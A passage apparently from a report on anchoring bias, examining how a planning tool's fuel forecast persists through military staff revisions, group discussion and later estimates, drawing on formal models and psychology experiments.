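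There are also fewer revisions than documents, because an office that copies the figure into a new format does not change it. If three of the four offices only copy the figure and the fourth revises it using an independent estimate, 70 per cent of the error still remains at the end.

A single office could remove the whole bias by ignoring the inherited figure and reporting its own independent estimate. But with a standard deviation of 8,000 litres, that estimate could easily be far too high or too low. In a long chain of independent offices that each move the figure 30 per cent of the way towards their own estimate, the random errors partly cancel, and the final figure has a standard deviation of only about 3,400 litres. If each office moves it 60 per cent of the way, the standard deviation is about 5,200 litres. Smaller revisions therefore remove an initial error more slowly but make the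 final figure less sensitive to the last office's mistakes.

### Bargaining over an existing draft

Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, found a similar trade-off in a model of negotiation. They illustrate the model with a research lab in which the professor drafts a rule and pairs of students then revise it. Each person in the model has an ideal outcome on a line. In each round, two people picked at random agree on an outcome, which becomes the starting point for the next pair.

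Within a round, anchoring comes first. Both people shift the position they argue for towards the existing outcome by a fraction λ of the distance. With λ = 0 they argue for exactly what they want, and as λ approaches 1 they hardly ask for any change. Then they bargain, and if they cannot agree, the existing outcome stands. Under a standard theory of bargaining, they settle on the middle one of three values: their two positions and the existing outcome. Together, the two steps give the update rule

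O(t) = (1 − λ) × median{U, V, O(t − 1)} + λ × O(t − 1)

where O(t − 1) is the existing outcome, O(t) the new one, and U and V the two people's ideals.

How many days of fuel a brigade should hold in reserve, for example, depends partly on preference. If the draft has two days, the two officers would like four and seven, and λ is 0.5, then the median of 2, 4 and 7 is 4, and the draft moves halfway from two to four and becomes three days. If the officers would like one and seven days, the median is 2 and the draft stays the same, as it does whenever the two officers want to move it in opposite directions.

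To find out how long the first draft matters, Tu and Goel compare two copies of the process that start from different drafts but bring together the same pairs in the same order. On average, each round shrinks the gap between the copies to at most (1 + λ)/2 of its previous size. For any point between the two drafts, the chance that a random pair will have one member on each side of it is at most a half. In that case the pair's opposed wishes preserve the gap at that point. Otherwise bargaining alone would close it, but anchoring still preserves a fraction λ. The largest average share that can remain is therefore

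½ + ½ × λ = (1 + λ)/2

This factor is 0.5 without anchoring, 0.75 for λ = 0.5 and 0.9 for λ = 0.8. The average effect of the first draft is certain to be below 1 per cent of the original gap after 7, 17 and 44 rounds respectively.

Disagreement can make the influence of a starting draft last longer than it does in the chain of offices. If each office moves 30 per cent of the way (λ = 0.7), 24 per cent of the original error remains after four independent offices. In Tu and Goel's model with the same λ, up to 52 per cent of the gap between two starting drafts can remain after four rounds, because some pairs disagree about which way to move the draft and leave it unchanged.

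In the long run, stronger anchoring can improve the outcome. Tu and Goel measure quality by the average distance between the outcome and people's ideals. Once the process has run so long that the first draft no longer matters, raising λ never increases the expected distance and often reduces it. Anchoring makes each pair move the outcome a shorter way towards its own wishes, so the outcome reflects many pairs instead of the last few. When ideals are spread evenly along the line, the average distance is 14 per cent above the lowest possible without anchoring, and less than 2 per cent above it with λ = 0.8. For the least favourable population, however, the average distance is about 21 per cent above the minimum at every strength of anchoring.

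The model includes people's preferences but no true value. An outcome is good if it is close to what people want, which is reasonable for a lab rule and may be for a fuel reserve, but the amount of fuel the brigade will burn does not depend on what anyone wants. One could reinterpret the ideals as private estimates, but the process would then settle around the participants' estimates. If these centre on 57,500 litres because everyone has seen the machine's figure, anchoring would make the group settle more firmly around 57,500.

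Most staffs also make too few revisions to reach the long run. A figure may pass through only four or five before an operation begins, and over so few rounds, strong anchoring mainly preserves the first draft. Tu and Goel also assume that everyone has the same λ, although a junior officer might be much more reluctant than a colonel to ask for large changes.

### Who speaks first

The order of speakers can give one estimate an advantage even if nobody is personally prone to anchoring. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, model a group that has to agree on a number. The members speak in a fixed order. After each speaker, everyone else moves to a weighted average of their own estimate and the one they have just heard, giving more weight to speakers they consider more reliable. The group repeats this until everyone agrees.

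If all members regard each other as equally reliable, they move halfway toward the speaker's figure each time, and each speaker ends up with twice the influence of the next. In a group of five, the first speaker's initial figure gets 16/31 of the weight in the final consensus, or 52 per cent. The others get 26, 13, 6 and 3 per cent. The second member has already moved halfway toward the first speaker's figure before speaking, so the first figure influences the group again through the second.

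Suppose one officer brings the machine's estimate of 50,000 litres to the meeting and the other four have independently arrived at 65,000. The group settles on about 57,300 litres if that officer speaks first and about 64,500 if the officer speaks last. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad contrast their model with an older one by the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, in which all members reveal and update their figures at the same time. With equal weights, that procedure would give the plain average of 62,000 litres.

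In simulations where members differed in reliability, the advantage of speaking first persisted even when all the other members were more reliable than the first speaker. It shrank when the first speaker was far less reliable and the others could tell. Officers often cannot tell how reliable a tool is in unfamiliar conditions, so the advantage of a first machine estimate may not shrink in this way.

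Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call the members of their group boundedly rational, but the averaging rule has an obvious weakness because the members don't account for how much of a later speaker's figure came from an earlier one. The model also cannot represent any special influence of the last speaker, which Hartmann and Rafiee Rad consider plausible. They found no established empirical evidence for the effect they describe, only anecdotes and hints from research on company boards.

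In a later model, members exchange rankings of three options instead of numbers. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, simulated groups of 3 to 99 people to compare speaking first with having the most influence over others. They counted how often a member's initial ranking was at least as close to the final group ranking as anyone else's. In groups of three, this was true of the most influential member in 64 per cent of runs and of the first speaker in 54 per cent. In groups of seven, the figure for the most influential member was 32 per cent, lower than the first speaker's. In groups of 26 or more, it was 35 to 37 per cent for first speakers and about 8 per cent for ordinary members.

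Rank may therefore matter more than speaking order when a commander talks to two advisers, and less in a crowded briefing. The two effects also reinforce each other. In groups of 23 or more, the result was always closest to the first speaker's opinion when that speaker also had the most influence. If a commander opens a large meeting by repeating the machine estimate, discussion is unlikely to move the group away from it.

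### Cascades

In the models so far, people move towards others by a fixed rule. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in 1992 that people who draw correct inferences from each other's choices can also end up copying a mistake. They called this an informational cascade.

Suppose that officers say in turn whether five trucks are enough, and that each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and they follow their own evidence in a tie. The first officer has only their own evidence to follow. If the second agrees, the third can infer that both have evidence for the same answer. Even if the third officer's own evidence points the other way, it is outnumbered two to one, so it is sensible to agree with the others. From the third answer on, the answers add nothing to what the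 group knows, because each officer would agree whatever their own evidence. About 16 per cent of long sequences end in a cascade of wrong answers. If 21 officers voted simultaneously, the majority would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time.

A machine estimate can start the cascade before anyone speaks. Suppose the officers correctly believe that the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and that its answer is stronger evidence than any one officer has. The first officer should then go along with the tool. The second officer knows this, so learns nothing from the first officer's agreement and does the same. Everyone has reasoned well, but the group is wrong as often as the tool, 20 per cent of the time, however many members it has. If five officers described their evidence and combined it correctly with the tool's answer, they would be wrong only about 12 per cent of the time.

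The problem is worse when people reveal less of their evidence. A figure in litres reveals more of an officer's evidence than a yes or no, which conceals nearly all of it. If an officer reports 58,000 when the tool and a colleague have both given 50,000, the officer is clearly responding to something else. Full cascades are therefore a better model of decisions such as approving a plan than of estimates on a fine scale. Officers can break a cascade by explaining their reasons in a meeting, but not if each of them only says "no change".

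### Counting one source several times

The officers in a cascade understand that some answers carry no new information, but in practice people may not notice this. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. Someone's influence then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. Their earlier paper, *A Model of Persuasion* (2000), likens this failure to treating the people one listens to as a representative sample of those with useful information.

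In the fuel example, let the supply officer's own reading be 65,000 litres, and let it be as reliable as the machine's 50,000. The supply officer averages the two and reports 57,500. The transport officer has no separate evidence and averages that report with the machine's figure, which gives 53,750. The chief of staff now has 50,000, 57,500 and 53,750, and averages all three:

(50,000 + 57,500 + 53,750) / 3 = 53,750

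There are only two independent sources, and weighting them equally would give 57,500. The machine's figure instead received three-quarters of the weight because all three reports included it.

A group can also give the machine estimate too much weight when each member has weighed the evidence correctly. If the machine estimate is as accurate as one officer's reading, an officer working alone should give it half the weight. If five officers do this and average their answers, the machine estimate still gets half the weight. But the group has six equally accurate sources, the five readings and the machine estimate, so the machine estimate should get only a sixth. With the 15,000-litre error in this example, the correct weighting would make the group's answer 2,500 litres too low instead of 7,500. The officers therefore have to report their judgements from before they saw the machine estimate,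 so that the group can add the estimate once at the end.

A machine estimate on a shared screen is about as well connected as a source can be, because every section can see it, mention it to others and hear it back from them. On DeMarzo and colleagues' account, these connections alone would give the estimate more influence than its accuracy warrants.

### Which assumptions fit a staff

The least safe assumption is that the officers' readings are independent. The US Army's planning tools share many of their consumption factors, and officers in one headquarters read the same reports. If the errors in the five officers' own readings had a correlation of 0.5, the mean of those readings would have a standard deviation of about 6,200 litres instead of 3,600, even if nobody had seen the machine estimate. In a chain, shared data create the lower limit on the error, and adding more offices cannot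 bring the error below it. Staff work is therefore probably closer to the column of the chain table in which the offices already share half the error than to the other column, although the exact share is only an illustration.

The supply section is responsible for a staff's fuel figure and the commander decides on the plan, so majority rule describes the process poorly. The outcome of a meeting depends on whether the others persuade one particular officer. If they don't, the group is wrong as often as that officer is. The result can be worse than a vote when the officer who ran the tool is more attached to its output than the others are.

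In Tu and Goel's model, the existing outcome stands unless people agree to change it. This is more realistic than Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's assumption that members take a plain average if they cannot agree in time. Staffs need some figure to continue planning, so they keep the old one while an argument is unresolved. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's fixed order of speakers does resemble a formal briefing, in which sections usually report in a set sequence.

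Fixed weights are doubtful when a figure looks absurd. An officer would discard a forecast of 5,000 litres a day for a whole brigade rather than move a fixed fraction of the way towards it. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad mention a model by Hegselmann and Krause that can represent this, because its members consider only opinions close enough to their own. Under such a rule, a huge error would disappear quickly, but a moderate one could last because it is believable, such as a forecast of 50,000 litres when officers would have guessed 65,000.

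All these models also leave out new evidence. They suit the days before an operation, when officers can only exchange forecasts. Once vehicles start moving, the staff receives daily consumption reports from outside the chain, and each office's own estimate can improve. The lower limit on the error then falls, if someone compares the reports with the forecast.

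## Experiments comparing group and individual anchoring

Whether a meeting weakens an anchor depends on how its members settle on a figure. They may average their estimates, side with the majority or let one member correct the rest. Psychologists and economists have studied this by giving the same anchors to people working alone and to people in small groups. Each group produces only one answer, so an experiment with hundreds of participants may yield only a few dozen group answers.

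### Groups that stayed anchored

*The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, published in *Social Behavior and Personality*, describes an experiment in which participants saw a high or a low anchor and made decisions alone, then in a group, then alone again. The anchor influenced groups in much the same way as individuals. But discussion moved people's choices further from the anchor than before, and the choices stayed there after the groups split up.

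Both results can be true. If discussion lowers the anchoring index from 0.30 to 0.20, the group is less anchored than its members were but still anchored.

The last round suggests that members had not gone along with the group just to end the discussion, because they could have returned to their old answers once they were alone. In a headquarters, officers who had changed their minds this way would take the new figure back to their own running estimates.

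Discussion may have helped because it tends to push people further in the direction they already lean. After a low anchor, most members probably think the true value is higher, and each then hears the others' reasons for going higher. This would help a staff whose officers already suspect the machine estimate is too low, but would do harm if they all wrongly thought it was slightly too high. People may also move away from an anchor simply because someone asks them again. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison group that answers three times without discussion.

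Whyte and Sebenius (1997), in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, found that anchoring was as strong in groups as in individuals. Their participants, 105 MBA students and 135 experienced managers, prepared for a two-party negotiation over a single issue. Just before it was due to start, they received an unreliable number. This number influenced their first offers, the results they hoped for and the worst results they would accept, even though they also had relevant figures, such as what they would lose if the talks failed. The effect was as clear among managers as among students.

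The effect on the worst acceptable result is surprising, because a negotiator can work out that result from the alternatives. A seller whose only other buyer offers 80,000 dollars has no financial reason to refuse 85,000, whatever number someone mentioned earlier. The experiment is therefore evidence against an obvious remedy, showing people more relevant figures to counter the bad one.

Whyte and Sebenius also examined how the groups reached their figures. If a majority agreed at the outset, the group adopted its view. Otherwise, the group tended to average the figures its members had wanted before they met. The groups combined figures that were already anchored, rather than adjusting away from the anchor together as an individual might. Neither voting nor averaging removed the error that those figures shared.

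#### Equal anchoring with fewer errors

A group can be as anchored as an individual and still make fewer mistakes. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* reports an experiment on a standard problem from operations research. A newsvendor must decide how many papers to order before knowing how many customers will come, and loses money on both unsold papers and missed sales. The best order is the one for which

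probability that demand is no higher than the order = cost of one too few / (cost of one too few + cost of one too many)

The same rule applies to fuel. Suppose running a litre short is three times as bad for a brigade as having a litre left over. The brigade should order enough to cover its needs with a probability of 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. If daily consumption is normally distributed with a mean of 65,000 litres and a standard deviation of 8,000, it should order about 70,400 litres, so a planner who anchors on average consumption will order too little.

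Participants in the newsvendor experiment worked alone or in groups of three, and had several pieces of information that could serve as anchors. They tended to start from whichever value was closer to the best order, rather than all fixing on average demand. Groups were as inclined to anchor as individuals, but less prone to error.

Averaging would produce roughly this result, since it cancels errors that differ between members but not a bias they share. Members can also catch each other's arithmetic mistakes. A staff's agreed figure may therefore look more competent than an individual's, and contain fewer obvious mistakes, while staying just as close to the machine estimate.

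A finding of "no difference" between groups and individuals can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. Suppose an experiment shows each of two anchors to 20 individuals and 20 groups of three, 160 people in all. The anchors are the 15th and 85th percentiles of normally distributed answers, and each group simply averages its members' figures. On a single question, the difference between the individuals' and groups' anchoring indices would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.42, so the experiment could easily miss a drop from 0.50 among individuals to 0.30 among groups. Asking more questions narrows the margin.

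### Facts, probabilities and prices

Meub and Proeger found that the effect of working in a group depended on the kind of question. *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), an online outline of their draft paper, describes how individuals and groups of three answered 15 questions, five each on factual knowledge, likelihoods and prices. A calibration group supplied the anchors. Participants earned between 5 and 15 euros, depending partly on their accuracy.

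Across all 15 questions, the anchoring index was 0.52 for individuals and 0.34 for groups. High anchors seemed to have more influence than low ones. Groups and individuals answered alike when asked whether they had perceived a problem with anchoring, so groups were apparently less influenced by the anchor without being more aware of it.

The journal version, *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, reports that groups reduced anchoring on factual questions but did not eliminate it. Groups and individuals were equally biased on probabilities and prices.

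The word "equally" may be too strong, given the averages in the draft. If the overall index is the plain average of the three kinds of question, and groups gained nothing on probabilities or prices, their whole advantage of 0.18 must come from factual questions. Their index on those questions would then have to be 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 lower than that of individuals, who had an index of only 0.52 overall. This could be the case if individuals were unusually anchored on facts. Or groups may have done slightly better on probabilities or prices, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

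#### How averaging can look like correction

Part of the groups' advantage could come from the index, which compares medians. Averaging within a group can move the median even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose that after an anchor of 20, six people in ten answer 20, while the other four know something about the subject and answer 70. After an anchor of 80, six in ten answer 80 and four answer 30. People are then put into random groups of three, and each group reports the average of its members' answers.

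| | Median after the anchor of 20 | Median after the anchor of 80 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 20 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Groups that average | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.44 |

The index falls by more than half even though no one has persuaded anyone else. The average bias is unchanged, because the mean answers are 40 and 60 for both individuals and groups. A fairer test would compare real groups with the averaged answers of three people who worked alone.

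This effect would be strongest on questions that a few people can answer and the rest can only guess. General knowledge questions fit that description better than questions about probabilities do, so the effect might explain some of the difference Meub and Proeger found between kinds of question. The example is extreme, and real answers are less neatly divided.

#### Demonstrable answers and judgement

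Meub and Proeger have a different explanation. They distinguish intellective tasks, which have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others, from judgemental tasks, which have no such answer. Groups reduced anchoring only on tasks that were mainly intellective.

A task can have a true answer without being intellective, because the group may be unable to prove that answer. A house will sell for some price, but nobody in the group can prove what it will be. A general-knowledge question lies between an intellective task and a house-price estimate. Someone who remembers the length of a river usually cannot prove it on the spot, but the others may recognise the figure or be convinced by the person's reason for knowing it.

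Most staff estimates combine demonstrable parts with parts that rest on judgement:

| Estimate | What an officer can demonstrate | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel requirement | Number of vehicles, length of the route, published consumption rate | How mud, hills and fighting will change the rate |
| Convoy travel time | Distance, loading time, number of trucks | Speed on damaged roads, delays |
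| Enemy strength | Vehicles counted in photographs, the unit's normal size | Recent losses, vehicles nobody has seen |
| Chance that a bridge stays usable | The weight it can carry | Whether the enemy will attack it |
| Size of the fuel reserve | Storage capacity | How much risk the commander accepts |

Whether a meeting catches an error then depends on where the error came from. Suppose the brigade that burns 65,000 litres a day has 500 vehicles, each driving 100 kilometres a day and using 1.3 litres per kilometre. A planning tool that assumes 1.0 litre per kilometre forecasts 50,000 litres. A tool with the right rate gives almost the same forecast if it omits 115 vehicles from its list, since 385 × 100 × 1.3 = 50,050.

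The staff sees 50,000 litres in both cases. An officer can prove from the unit's equipment list that vehicles are missing, so, based on Meub and Proeger's results, discussion should do more to correct that error than to correct the rate.

Showing the staff the vehicles, distance and rate separately, instead of only their product, would therefore help, because officers can check a list of 385 vehicles but can't check 50,000 litres just by looking at the figure. The rate becomes easier to demonstrate once the operation has begun and everyone can read the first days' consumption reports. Before then, discussing the rate is more like answering the questions on which groups did no better than individuals.

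Unlike laboratory participants answering general knowledge questions, officers in a headquarters can look things up and telephone a battalion. Their groups should therefore be better at correcting factual errors, unless they accept the approved tool's output as proof.

### Accountability and competition

*The anchoring-bias in groups* (De Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu, 2018) reports three studies of groups making numerical decisions. Groups whose members cooperated were susceptible to anchors. The bias was weaker when the researchers made groups accountable for their process or when members were motivated to compete.

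People who are accountable for their process expect to explain how they reached a decision. When they are accountable only for the outcome, others judge just whether the decision turned out well. An officer who will have to explain a fuel forecast has a reason to ask where it came from and what it leaves out. If only the outcome counts, the officer may feel safest using the approved tool's figure, which provides an excuse if the fuel runs out.

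In *Motivated information processing and group decision-making*, Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2007) had already studied process accountability in groups that chose between options. The accountable groups chose the correct option more often. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed this to a stronger wish to understand the problem, which led members to process information more systematically. Groups whose members initially preferred different options also exchanged more information and made better decisions.

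That experiment makes the later result easier to understand, although it did not concern anchors. It also supports letting officers form different estimates before they meet. If they have all seen the figure of 50,000 litres, they may start from similar views and have little reason to exchange evidence.

De Wilde and colleagues then asked whether the anchor affected the group's decision by shaping each member's preferences from the start or by distorting the discussion, with members mainly mentioning facts that fitted the anchor. They found evidence that the anchor had a fast and early influence on individual preferences, but no evidence that it biased the exchange of information.

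This fits what Whyte and Sebenius found by another method. Members arrive with anchored figures, and the group combines them. A chair who makes sure that everybody speaks and shares their evidence may therefore be intervening too late. Having officers write down their own estimates before anyone opens the planning tool would address the problem earlier. The evidence on biased discussion is less firm than the evidence on early preferences, since a study can easily miss a subtle difference in what people choose to mention.

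If the anchor takes effect early, the timing of accountability probably matters too. Officers who know in advance that they must explain their method can question the machine estimate while forming a first view. If they learn this only when they prepare the briefing, they may just look for reasons to support a figure they have already accepted. The commander can still hear conclusions first, as the US Army trainers advise, and then ask one section to explain its method, so long as the sections cannot know beforehand which of them will be asked.

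Competition is harder to recommend. It could weaken an anchor because members who want their own view to win have a reason to doubt what others propose and defend their own figure. A supply officer and an operations officer with different interests might challenge each other's numbers. But they might also withhold information, and a brigade that sends rival fuel requests to its division can disrupt its own deliveries. Asking one officer to argue against the machine estimate might bring some of the benefit with less risk of these problems, although de Wilde and colleagues' result does not show that an assigned critic works as well as a real rival.

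### Groups around one trusted person

Headquarters have commanders and recognised experts, so officers do not trust everyone's figures equally. Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024), in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, tested whether the pattern of trust within a group affects how strongly the group anchors. They concluded that groups centred on one trusted person are more biased than individuals, but in their published figures these groups appear less biased.

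The researchers asked 264 management students to name between four and ten people whose competence they trusted, and to mark the two they trusted more and the two they trusted less. They used the answers to put 124 of the students into 31 groups of four. In ten groups, called cliques, all the members trusted each other. In another ten, called stars, the members trusted one central person but not each other. In the remaining eleven, called nulls, nobody trusted anybody else in the group. The other 140 students worked alone.

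Everyone had nine minutes for six questions about amounts of money, such as the sale price of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* and Amazon's profit in 2015. Each question came with a high or low anchor. The questionnaire had two versions with opposite anchors, so about five groups of each type saw each anchor.

Palombi and colleagues measured the bias with the anchor effectiveness index, which is how far the answers lie from the unanchored median toward the anchor, in percentile points. The index therefore cannot exceed 50, but they report totals between 51 and 59.

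The published index values appear to be plain averages of the percentiles. For cliques on the first question, the mean percentile was 22 after the low anchor and 82 after the high one. The paper gives the index as 52, the average of the two. By the stated definition, the scores are 50 − 22 = 28 and 82 − 50 = 32, which makes the index 30.

The mistake matters because percentiles mean opposite things under the two anchors. After a low anchor, a higher percentile means that people stayed further from the anchor. An average of the percentiles counts this resistance as extra bias. Applying the definition to the published means gives the last column here:

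| | Mean percentile after low anchors | Mean percentile after high anchors | Published index | Index by the stated definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 28 | 74 | 51 | 23 |
| Cliques | 27 | 77 | 52 | 25 |
| Stars | 40 | 76 | 59 | 18 |
| Nulls | 40 | 69 | 54 | 15 |

The order now reverses, with stars and nulls showing less anchoring than individuals and cliques showing slightly more. Almost all of the difference comes from the low anchors. At one point the paper says that individuals were more biased than null groups under low anchors, which agrees with the percentiles but contradicts the paper's conclusion.

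Even the corrected order rests on little evidence. The paper's statistical tests compare the types of group across the six questions, so each test has only six pairs of numbers, however many people took part. Whenever all six differences point the same way, this test gives z = 2.201 and p = 0.0277, and the paper reports exactly these values for several of its main comparisons.

The test also takes little account of how large the differences are. With the corrected index, stars are less anchored than individuals on all six questions, so the test would again give p = 0.0277, even though the difference on three of those questions is less than half a percentile point. The paper's own overall comparison of stars and individuals gave p = 0.0747, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the paper found no significant differences under high anchors.

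The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to trust during the experiment. Palombi and colleagues could not assign students to cliques at random, because a clique needs four people who already trust each other. They formed the cliques first, then the stars, then the nulls, and asked everyone left over to work alone. Four students who rate each other's competence highly may know more, or think more alike, than four who do not. Finally, the tables appear to contain a copying error, because stars and nulls have the same result for the first question under the low anchor, down to the standard deviation, and the same overall result under low anchors.

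The experiment thus gives no good reason to believe that a trusted leader makes a group more anchored. A group that always follows one member would be more anchored than people working alone only if the anchor influenced that member more than the others. A useful experiment would record the trusted person's private estimate before the discussion and compare groups where that person has seen the machine estimate with groups where someone else has.

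Palombi and colleagues also describe how discussion might protect a group. Each member's preference becomes an internal anchor that competes with the external one. Whyte and Sebenius's groups did follow their members' preferences, but those preferences were already biased toward the external anchor. Competing figures can only help if at least some come from people who have not been influenced by the machine estimate or who have good evidence against it.

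### Evidence for amplification

In *An experimental study on social anchoring*, Meub and Proeger found that an anchor derived from other participants' decisions biased estimates more than a neutral anchor did. They attributed the difference to pressure to conform. They also note that anchors outside the laboratory often come from other people's visible decisions, as in auctions or the property market.

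The participants did not discuss their answers, so the experiment does not show that a meeting amplifies anchoring, but it suggests what could happen when colleagues repeat a machine estimate. Once the supply and transport officers have both briefed the tool's estimate of 50,000 litres, two colleagues appear to believe it, and a third officer would have to contradict them to give a different figure. If both officers merely read out the tool's output, giving the estimate extra weight because they repeated it counts the same evidence twice.

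Discussion can push a group's number beyond what most of its members wanted. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) had more than 3,000 jury-eligible people judge legal cases alone and then deliberate in more than 500 mock juries. A jury's dollar award was systematically higher than the median award its members had favoured beforehand. The researchers called this a severity shift and attributed it to jurors finding arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When participants instead rated how severely to punish the defendant, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

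This large experiment compared each jury with its own members. However, it did not vary an anchor, so its results do not show whether deliberation strengthens or weakens an anchor's effect. An upward shift would move awards towards a high anchor and away from a low one.

A severity shift could look like amplified anchoring, even if jurors don't think about the anchor again during discussion. Suppose a lawyer's demand of $1 million leads individual jurors to favour $200,000, and a demand of $2 million leads them to favour $400,000. The anchoring index is the gap between the awards divided by the gap between the demands, or 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2. If discussion doubles every award, the gap between the awards becomes $400,000 and the index rises to 0.4. If discussion instead adds $100,000 to every award, the index stays at 0.2.

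Fuel planning may have a similar imbalance, since a brigade that runs dry is in more trouble than one with fuel left over. Officers who argue for a larger margin would then win more often than those who argue for a smaller one. This would help correct a machine estimate of 50,000 litres when the brigade needs 65,000, but would add to the waste if the estimate were already too high.

### Conditions that predict the outcome

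Discussion helps most when the members who know more also have more influence. *Wise teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) examined when discussion makes a group's judgement better or worse than the average of its members' first, independent answers. The predictor is collective confidence calibration, which is high when the more accurate members are also more confident.

In the fuel example, suppose four officers arrive at 57,500 litres after seeing the machine estimate, while a fifth, who has recent consumption reports, arrives at 65,000. The plain average is 59,000. If confidence gives the fifth officer three times as much influence as each of the others, the group settles on about 60,700, which reduces the bias. Now suppose the fifth officer instead ran the tool and still believes its estimate of 50,000. The plain average is 56,000, and the same threefold influence lowers it to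 about 54,300, which increases the bias.

A precise figure from an approved tool could easily make an officer with weaker evidence more confident than one with stronger evidence. An officer who thinks the roads "look bad" may speak more hesitantly than a colleague who reads 50,000 from a screen, even if the roads are the better evidence. A chair could ask each officer for evidence that did not come from the tool, and give more time to those who have some.

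A group is most likely to weaken the anchor when an officer can show what is wrong with the machine estimate, such as vehicles missing from a list. Process accountability should also help, especially if officers know about it before they see the figure. When everyone has already seen the figure and the dispute is about something like consumption on unfamiliar roads, the group is more likely to retain the anchor, because groups tend to follow their majority or compromise between members' estimates.

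The case that group discussion amplifies anchoring rests more on theory and related findings than on experiments that varied an anchor and let people talk. The danger is greatest if most officers have already accepted the machine estimate and the group then votes, or if the member most attached to the estimate is also the most influential. The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of rank, since most participants were students or people unfamiliar with military command. A captain who disagrees with a colonel has more to lose than a student who disagrees with a classmate, so a staff may find it harder than these groups did to use what its best-informed member knows.

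## Experiments in which a first number is followed by later estimates

By the time a staff revises a fuel forecast, its officers have read other figures, worked on other problems and perhaps closed the planning tool. Most of the group experiments end once the group has answered, so they can't show whether the first number still influences the same officer a week later, or the officer who takes over the job.

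Most experiments on later estimates study whether a number persists in one person's mind. Far fewer follow a judgement as it passes between people.

### When a second number arrives

Bixter and Luhmann (2025), in *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, showed people both a low and a high anchor before asking for an estimate. Their estimates fell between those of people shown only the low anchor and those of people shown only the high one, so each anchor reduced the other's effect. The anchor shown first had more influence, and a second experiment found the same with both plausible and implausible anchors.

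Suppose an officer reads two estimates, 50,000 litres a day from the tool and 80,000 from a colleague, and gives whichever comes first 60 per cent of the weight. The officer arrives at 62,000 litres if the tool's estimate came first and 68,000 if the colleague's did, although the evidence is the same.

In Bixter and Luhmann's third experiment, participants did a distracting task after each anchor, and the first anchor's advantage was no longer statistically significant, though a small one may have remained. The first number may have more influence mainly when people are still thinking about it as the second arrives. Interruptions are constant in a headquarters, so the tool's figure may have a smaller advantage there than in a quiet laboratory.

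Order made no detectable difference in a more realistic task. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students the file on a manslaughter case and asked what sentence they would pass. The file held police, medical and witness reports, and the sentences the prosecution and defence demanded. Both demands influenced the students, whichever came first. The students could look back at either demand, as a judge can consult notes, which may have removed any advantage of coming first. An officer with both fuel figures on the desk can also look back at either one.

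The experiment also tested how people combine two anchors. The demands were 105 and 75 months in one version and 153 and 27 in another, so both pairs averaged 90. If every student had averaged the two demands, the sentences would have clustered around the same value in both versions. The results fitted better with some students following the prosecution and others the defence. Officers who have seen two fuel figures may likewise give estimates that look balanced on average, even though each officer has followed only one of the figures.

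A second number can help most when the first is extreme. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* reports three controlled experiments in which single anchors had their usual effect, but adding a moderate second anchor reversed it. With both anchors, people gave less extreme estimates when the first was extreme than when it was moderate, because they relied more on the second. A believable error should therefore last longer than an absurd one, as in the model by Hegselmann and Krause.

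### How long the pull lasts

In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) put 12 other questions between each anchor and the estimate it might influence. The 512 participants considered 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a waterfall. For each object, a device like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants judged whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller than that number. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the sizes in the same order.

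The anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates averaged 234 metres higher after an anchor of 1,000 than after an anchor of 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 173 to 294). This difference is about 23 per cent of the distance between the anchors, comparable to an anchoring index of 0.23. The effect appeared for every object. Distraction may therefore remove an anchor's advantage over a competing anchor without eliminating its effect on estimates.

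The effect of an anchor can last much longer than one session. Bahník cites an experiment by Mussweiler that found an effect after a week, and one by Yoon and Fong that found an effect on how people valued goods after eight weeks. In the second experiment, the effect weakened over time, but its size did not depend on whether people remembered the anchor correctly. An officer who has forgotten the tool's figure may therefore still be influenced by it when estimating fuel needs. This evidence applies less directly to fuel than to goods, because people may work out what a product is worth to them when they first see the anchor and later recall that value.

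People's own earlier estimates can also act as anchors, an effect called sequential anchoring. For example, estimating a raccoon's weight influences people's next estimate of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight does not. When people first estimate both a larger and a smaller object, the order of those two estimates makes no clear difference to the next one. If either has more influence, it seems to be the later one.

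Sequential anchoring could affect an officer who forecasts fuel for three battalions in a row. But in Bahník's experiment, participants' previous estimate had a much smaller and less certain effect than the random number they had compared with the object they were estimating. The tool's figure for a battalion should therefore influence the officer far more than the forecast the officer has just made for another battalion.

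### After the machine's advice stops

People can also pick up a machine's way of judging and apply it to new cases. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making a machine's errors after it stops advising them. Participants played doctors who had to identify a fictitious disease in images of tissue, simply by judging whether each image contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system labelled 50 of 60 images correctly but was wrong about all ten in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark.

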